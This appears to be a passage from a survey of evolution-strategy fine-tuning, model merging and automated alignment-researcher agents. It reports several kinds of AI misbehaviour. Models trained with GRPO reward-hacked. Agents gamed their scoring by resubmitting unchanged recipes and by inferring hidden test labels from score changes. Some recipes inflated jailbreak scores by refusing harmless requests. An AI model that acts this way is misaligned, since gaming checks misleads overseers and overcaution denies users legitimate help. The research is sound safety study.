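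ES uses the scores of its candidates, the noisy copies, to calculate new weights. It replaces the incumbent with these weights rather than with one of the copies, and keeps them without testing them.

### One step with two weights and four copies

If θ stands for the current weights and ε_i for the noise in copy i, that copy has the weights θ + σ · ε_i, where σ sets the size of the noise. After scoring N copies, the update is

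new θ = θ + (α/N) · (Z_1 ε_1 + Z_2 ε_2 + … + Z_N ε_N).

Here α sets the step size, and Z_i is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a model has two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and scores 62. Let σ be 0.1 and α be 0.05. For simplicity, each noise value here is +1 or −1 instead of a draw from a normal distribution.

| Copy | Noise | Weights | Score | Z |
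|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | 0.60, −0.10 | 60 | 1.34 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | 0.60, −0.30 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −1, +1 | 0.40, −0.10 | 40 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −1, −1 | 0.40, −0.30 | 30 | −1.34 |

The first weight rises by 0.05/4 · (1.34 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 1.34), or 0.045. The second rises by 0.05/4 · (1.34 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 1.34), or 0.022. The new weights are 0.545 and −0.178.

The scores in this example follow the formula 62 + 100a + 50b − 850(a² + b²), where a and b are the changes in the two weights. The new weights therefore score 65.5. The model improved even though all four copies were worse than the original, because the changes in the copies were too large and the update was a smaller step in a good direction.

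### Thirty copies for billions of weights

Earlier work on much smaller networks used a thousand copies or more per step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies to train seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Their program stores only a random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise from it, so training takes little more memory than running the model.

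The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers trained the models on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. ES raised average accuracy from 7.7 to 44.1 percent. With the same number of scored answers, GRPO raised it to 29.1 percent and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, raised it to 25.6 percent. The researchers used the same ES settings for every model but tuned the other two methods for each one.

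In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two of these models and got a different ranking. The table shows Countdown accuracy in percent and includes only the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO versions.

| Model and study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
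| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training, which slightly favours both methods. But that can hardly explain why GRPO scored 23 to 42 points higher in their experiments than in the original comparison, which probably used a weak version of GRPO. Across four tasks and both models, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 to 4 points.

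In a third study, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks separately. ES beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points when ES ran for 300 steps, and on three when it ran for 100. ES is therefore a serious competitor to GRPO, but neither method is clearly more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues also found less reward hacking with ES. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. ES did not do this even without the penalty. They suggest that ES is harder to exploit because it favours weights that still score well after small changes, which may stop a hack from working. The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

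### One score per copy or a number for every weight

An ES step with 30 copies of the model uses 30 scores, regardless of how many weights the model has. GRPO also starts with one score per answer, but it then works backward through the network to calculate how each weight affected the probability of the words in that answer. For a model with 7 billion weights, this calculation produces 7 billion numbers.

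Calculating gradients to get this extra information takes additional memory and requires a model in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects. ES can use any score and can train models that are hard to train with gradients, such as those whose weights are whole numbers.

### How a model improves when every copy is worse

The two-weight example resembles what happens in large models. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per step. Early in training, many copies beat the current model. Later, almost none did, so a loop that accepted only better candidates would have stopped there, but the model kept improving.

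ES can still learn because it compares the copies with one another. With 7 billion weights, random noise vectors typically differ in length by less than a thousandth of a percent. If the score falls about equally in all directions from the current weights, every copy therefore loses nearly the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, such as the 17 points that each copy lost in the example. The remaining differences show which directions are better.

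Smaller noise produced more copies that beat the current model but slowed training. Even tiny changes to the weights make the score jump irregularly, and with small noise these jumps hide the useful differences. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best copy's noise, scaled down to the size of a normal step. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average of all 30.

Their analysis also explains why adding more copies soon stops helping. In simplified form,

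expected gain per step ≈ α · s − α² · c/(2N),

where s measures how strongly and clearly the scores point in a useful direction, and c adds up how sharply the score curves downwards over all the weights. The number of copies N appears only in the second term, the damage from movement in useless directions. Once that damage is small, extra copies add little. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain levelled off at about 30.

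A 7-billion-weight model still moves about √(7 billion/30), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same geometry that ordinary ES is ineffective and unstable at this scale, and restricts the noise to a small set of directions known to reduce the loss. But ES clearly learned in the experiments above, which contradicts the claim that it is ineffective. It can learn despite the irrelevant movement because most directions barely affect the score on the training task.

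Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026) proposes another explanation, that good models are common near pretrained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by making 300 noisy copies of each model at several noise sizes, keeping the 20 best and scoring them on held-out problems. It found better models in 12 of 18 cases on school mathematics, but none for any model on three other behaviours. Copies that happen to be better may therefore help at the start of training on some tasks, but they can't explain the later progress in Dailey and colleagues' experiments.

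Even 30 copies may be more than ES needs. With a population of two, the normalized rewards Z are always +1 and −1, so a one-question difference between the two copies' scores moves the weights as far as a fifty-question difference. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a run with a population of two and pass-or-fail rewards collapsed with this normalization and recovered without it.

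### Forgetting

Weight changes that don't harm performance on the training task can still damage other abilities. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with ES, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, fell by about 10 percent from its peak. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

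Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps on each. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while training with GRPO instead raised it to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. Stopping early helps, because the model forgot much more of the earlier tasks after 300 ES steps per task than after 100.

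They explain the large movement as a random walk. If d is the number of weights and T the number of steps, then

distance moved ≈ α · √(d · T/N).

With 4 billion weights, 30 copies and α at 0.00075, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was random. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8, and left about 88 percent of them almost unchanged. By the same formula, using 1,024 copies instead of 30 would cut the random movement by a factor of almost six, so making it easier to run more copies might also reduce forgetting.

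### EGGROLL: cheaper noise

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Ordinary ES needs a separate random number for every entry of every matrix in every copy, and a GPU spends much of its time moving these numbers around. EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, builds the noise for each matrix from two thin matrices A and B:

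E = A · Bᵀ / √r.

The rank r is the number of columns in A and B, and it can be as low as 1. When r is 1, the noise in row i and column j is the i-th number in A times the j-th number in B. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its rank-1 noise requires only 8,192 random numbers.

The GPU also never has to build the noisy matrix. If x is the input to a layer with weights W, then for rank 1

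(W + σE) · x = W · x + σ · A · (Bᵀx).

All copies share W, so the GPU can handle the compute-heavy first part for many of them together. The second part needs little compute. The final update sums the noise from many copies, so it isn't limited to low rank.

Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL trains billion-weight models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES when the population is large, reaching up to 91 percent of the speed of running the model without training it. They also trained a small language model with whole-number weights from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per step. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a gradient-trained transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, but the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU hours as training the transformer.

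EGGROLL did better at improving an existing model. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 percent accuracy with EGGROLL, compared with 23 percent with GRPO in the same time on the same GPU. Part of the advantage came from using RWKV-7, a type of model that needs little memory per answer, which let EGGROLL generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

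Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that rank-1 noise raises the variance of the estimated update by only 0.098 percent for a matrix of width 4,096. They also construct a function on which rank-1 noise moves the weights away from the best solution, but this cannot happen when the score is close to a quadratic function of the weights over the range of the noise.

The larger inefficiency was that EGGROLL's released code scores each noise matrix twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi's version, LOO-ROLL, scores it once and compares the result with the average of the other copies. With equal running time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 of 14 settings, or 9 after correction for the number of tests. On school mathematics, the gains were 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 points for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights.

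### Merging models as recombination

Hoy and colleagues also averaged their ES-trained and GRPO-trained weights in different proportions. The averaged models stayed accurate, although the two methods had moved the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Model merging, which combines models with different skills, also relies on being able to combine weights without losing much accuracy.

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana AI automated the choice of how to combine them. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The parents were a Japanese language model and two English mathematics models, all trained further from the same base model, Mistral 7B. The basic formula is

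merged weights = base + λ_1 · (parent 1 − base) + λ_2 · (parent 2 − base) + …

If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in one parent and 0.55 in the other, and both λ values are 0.6, the merged weight is 0.59. The full method also randomly drops some of each parent's changes and resolves conflicts where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions.

The search adjusted only two numbers per parent, the mixing weight λ and the share of changes to keep. It used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the spread of its noise. Like the methods above, it received only one score per candidate, but it had to set six numbers instead of 7 billion. The merged model's knowledge came from the parents, which had learned it through gradient training.

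A second search kept the weights fixed and varied the order of layers. It repeated the full sequence of layers from two models three times, giving 192 positions, and selected which to use. It also adjusted scaling factors for signals passing between layers.

The selection score was accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The held-out test used 250 other problems.

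| Model | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4 and 30.0 |
| Merged with standard settings | 35.2 |
| Best parent after further training on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 |
| Evolved layer order | 36.4 |
| Both | 55.2 |

The evolved mixing weights clearly beat the standard settings. Changing the layer order added a further 3.2 points, or eight problems, which could be due to chance. Akiba and colleagues also tried every combination of parents for the layer search and reported the best scores, which may slightly inflate those results. Part of the overall gain came from answering in the right language, because the mathematics models sometimes reasoned correctly but in English.

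Merging also caused less forgetting than further training. The average score on nine Japanese tasks was 66.1 for the Japanese parent and 70.5 for the model with evolved mixing weights. Further training on the mathematics problems lowered this average for five of the six trained models, in one case from 56.5 to 37.5.

The parents must be compatible, however. Mixing weights requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same base model, so that a given weight plays a similar role in each. Reordering layers can in principle combine different architectures, but a layer may then receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Scaling those inputs helps, and removing the scaling factors from the evolved model cut its performance by more than 20 percent. But Akiba and colleagues found that scaling was not enough when one parent had been trained from the shared base model for much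 longer than the other.

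## Automated alignment researchers: changing weights by changing the training recipe

Self-training, evolution strategies and model merging change weights by a procedure that people chose in advance. An agent can instead search for the procedure. It writes a training recipe, a program that builds training data and adjusts a model's weights, and then tests the resulting model. The search produces a recipe that can also be used to train other models.

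In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this loop to alignment failures, which are behaviours that developers try to train out of a model, such as lying under pressure. The work was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The agents, called automated alignment researchers, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures separately, each in an open model with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

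### One round of the search

For each failure, four other agents first write a survey of published methods. Five agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the ranking of all recipes so far, and choose a recipe to try.
2. Write the code and a short paper that describes the method before any results exist.
3. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
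4. Send the trained weights to a separate evaluator, which returns scores but no test questions.
5. Post the scores and code to a shared forum, where the other agents can build on them.

Before each training run, another model reads the code and rejects any recipe that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.

Gemma 2 2B, the target model for deception, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But it may name Sydney if the user offers a tip for an answer they like, or asks it to continue a document that contains the mistake. The winning recipe trained the model on the answers it gave to the same questions without this pressure. It also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting every statement.

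### The tests and their roles

| Role | Tests | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three to five benchmarks for the failure | Agents see the scores and try to raise them |
| Ability check | 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions | Rejects a recipe if ability clearly falls |
| Hidden benchmark | Another benchmark for the same failure | Tests the top recipe, then picks the one for further tests |
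| Audit | Conversations that another model invents | Tests the chosen recipe |

The hidden benchmark usually comes from a different dataset or uses a different kind of task. For power seeking and privacy, it is a separate part of a benchmark on which the agents were already improving results, so it is a weaker test of whether the recipe generalizes.

### Share of the gap closed

Benchmarks start at different scores, so the evaluator converts each result into a share of the possible improvement:

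share of the gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score).

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.8, the recipe has closed 0.6 of the gap. The selection score is the geometric mean of these shares. For n benchmarks, that is

(share 1 · share 2 · … · share n)^(1/n).

The invented results below show how it differs from an ordinary average.

| Shares on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
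|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first recipe does nothing for the third benchmark, so it may have taught the model features of the other two instead of fixing the failure. An ordinary average gives it the same score as a recipe that improves all three, while the geometric mean gives it zero. In the main sycophancy run, the best recipe closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on another but scored only 26 percent overall, which implies that it closed less than 10 percent on the third.

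However, small measurement errors matter a great deal near zero. The benchmarks average about 200 questions. If the untrained model gets half of them right, a share has a standard error of about 0.07, so luck alone could produce the jump from 0 to 0.26 in the table.

### What the ability check can miss

The evaluator rejects a recipe if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any ability test lies entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and accuracy around 70 percent, each interval extends 6 or 7 points either way, so the intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

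There were smaller losses in following precise instructions. The score for this fell with all ten winning recipes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but all ten scores would be unlikely to fall by chance. The paper's revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says that the recipes "largely" preserve general ability, a qualification missing from the original abstract.

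If the two models got different results on a fifth of the 200 questions, a drop of about 6 points would equal two standard errors in a question-by-question comparison.

### Why the hidden benchmark becomes a validation set

The researchers first tested the top-ranked recipe for each failure on the hidden benchmark, which had not been used to choose it. In all ten cases, the model trained with the recipe beat the untrained model. If the recipes had no effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

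From the leading recipes, they then chose the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark for further testing. That score is partly luck, because the recipe was chosen for having the highest one. This makes the hidden benchmark a validation set, meaning data used to choose among finished candidates, so the final test has to use different data.

That test is an audit with Petri, an open-source tool. An auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the target for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (most harmful). Nobody used the audit to choose among these recipes, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audit may miss faults that Claude models tend to overlook.

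### Results for ten failures

The table shows the winning recipe's score on the selection benchmarks. These scores are somewhat too high because each is the best of many. The last column gives the size of the larger model on which the researchers reran the winning recipe.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal, not the goal itself | 96% | 2× |
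| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
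| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 2× |

The recipes also improved the larger models on the hidden benchmarks. This is good evidence that the recipes don't work only on one set of weights, though the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters. The evidence is also not fully independent of the selection, because the researchers had used the same benchmarks to pick the recipes.

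In the audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In a closer study with three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the recipe had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks.

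Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked recipes for the same two failures. A recipe near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 on deception and 2.5 on prompt injection, about as well as the winners. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore brought little improvement in the audit. With only four recipes for each failure, the researchers could not tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

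### Improving a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, the researchers gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best recipe closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but −12 and 2 percent on two others from the usual set, meaning the model got worse on one of them. The recipe still partly generalized, closing 69 percent of the gap on the hidden benchmark.

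A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks, and every team raised its score on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's best recipe on three benchmarks that team had not seen, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can also raise a jailbreak score by refusing harmless requests, so these experiments included a check for this. On one benchmark, the recipes that failed the check closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for those that passed.

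### Ten failures at once

A recipe that fixes one failure may worsen another, so the researchers also ran searches that scored ten kinds of harm together. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. With ten categories, a recipe can easily fail to improve one of them, and a plain geometric mean would then be zero however much the others improved. The selection score was therefore

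(number of categories improved / 10) · geometric mean of the shares in those categories.

A recipe that closes 0.6 of the gap in one category and nothing elsewhere scores 0.06.

The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. The search now used the audit to select recipes, so these are not held-out results. Fixing one kind of harm rarely made another significantly worse. Reducing harm conflicted mainly with helpfulness. For the 32-billion-weight model, the best accepted recipe scored 21.6 percent, while a rejected one reached 48.0 percent by refusing more harmless requests. Without the helpfulness check, the search would have chosen the less helpful model.

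In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison may favour the agent, because the agent had optimized for this audit.

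### What made the recipes work

The agents mostly refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their recipes trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The winning recipe made a frozen copy of the model, shifted the copy's internal activity away from sycophancy, and trained the original to match the copy's probabilities for each word.

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions. When agents could build any data but had to train the model by ordinary imitation of example answers, the best recipe closed 4.5 percent of the gap. Letting them also train the model to match a frozen copy's probabilities raised this to 18.7 percent, and allowing any method raised it to 26.4 percent. Each condition was run once on one model, but the differences suggest that the training objective mattered more than the data.

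The best score over the first 150 recipes was 23.3 percent with the shared forum and 17.1 percent without it. The difference could be due to chance, since repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than this.

Some agents also tried to exploit noise in the scores. A monitor that read the agents' records after the runs confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged recipe, hoping for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three of its ranking, but none of the 39 cases produced a winning recipe.

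### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best recipe beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents worked at once, so this took about 32 hours of agent time. Model calls cost roughly $4 per hour of agent time, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

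The comparison favors the agents in two main ways. First, people submitted a description and never saw a score, while the agents could revise their recipes repeatedly. The geometric mean makes this worse, because an untested idea that misses one benchmark scores zero, as every human idea for reward hacking and social bias did. Second, the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, whereas the study trained each human idea with three random seeds and did not pick a winner from many revisions.

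Anthropic's summary of the study reports that agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap, compared with 20 percent for people. The agents' figure is the average of the best recipes from several runs, while the human figure is the average of six ideas. The best human idea closed 68 percent and used the same basic method as the agents' best recipe, which was to train the model on its own honest answers. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour, not as a direct contest between agents and people. In this division, people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

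In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 searches started from a researcher's idea and 30 started from an idea the agent chose. Both groups did about equally well. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because the agents settled on similar methods within about 20 recipes.

### The earlier weak-to-strong study

An earlier Anthropic project used agents on a different problem, training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by

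performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the new method reaches 75, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. The later study's measure has the same form but uses the gap to a perfect score instead, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

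The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. In the later study, agents submitted trained models instead of answers, which prevents them from working out labels this way.

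Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half that. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. The researchers adjusted the methods' numerical settings for the new tasks, so these tests were not fully independent.

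In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not 0.97. They suspect it failed because they had asked the model for its preferences too simply, by having it choose between two replies with a single word.
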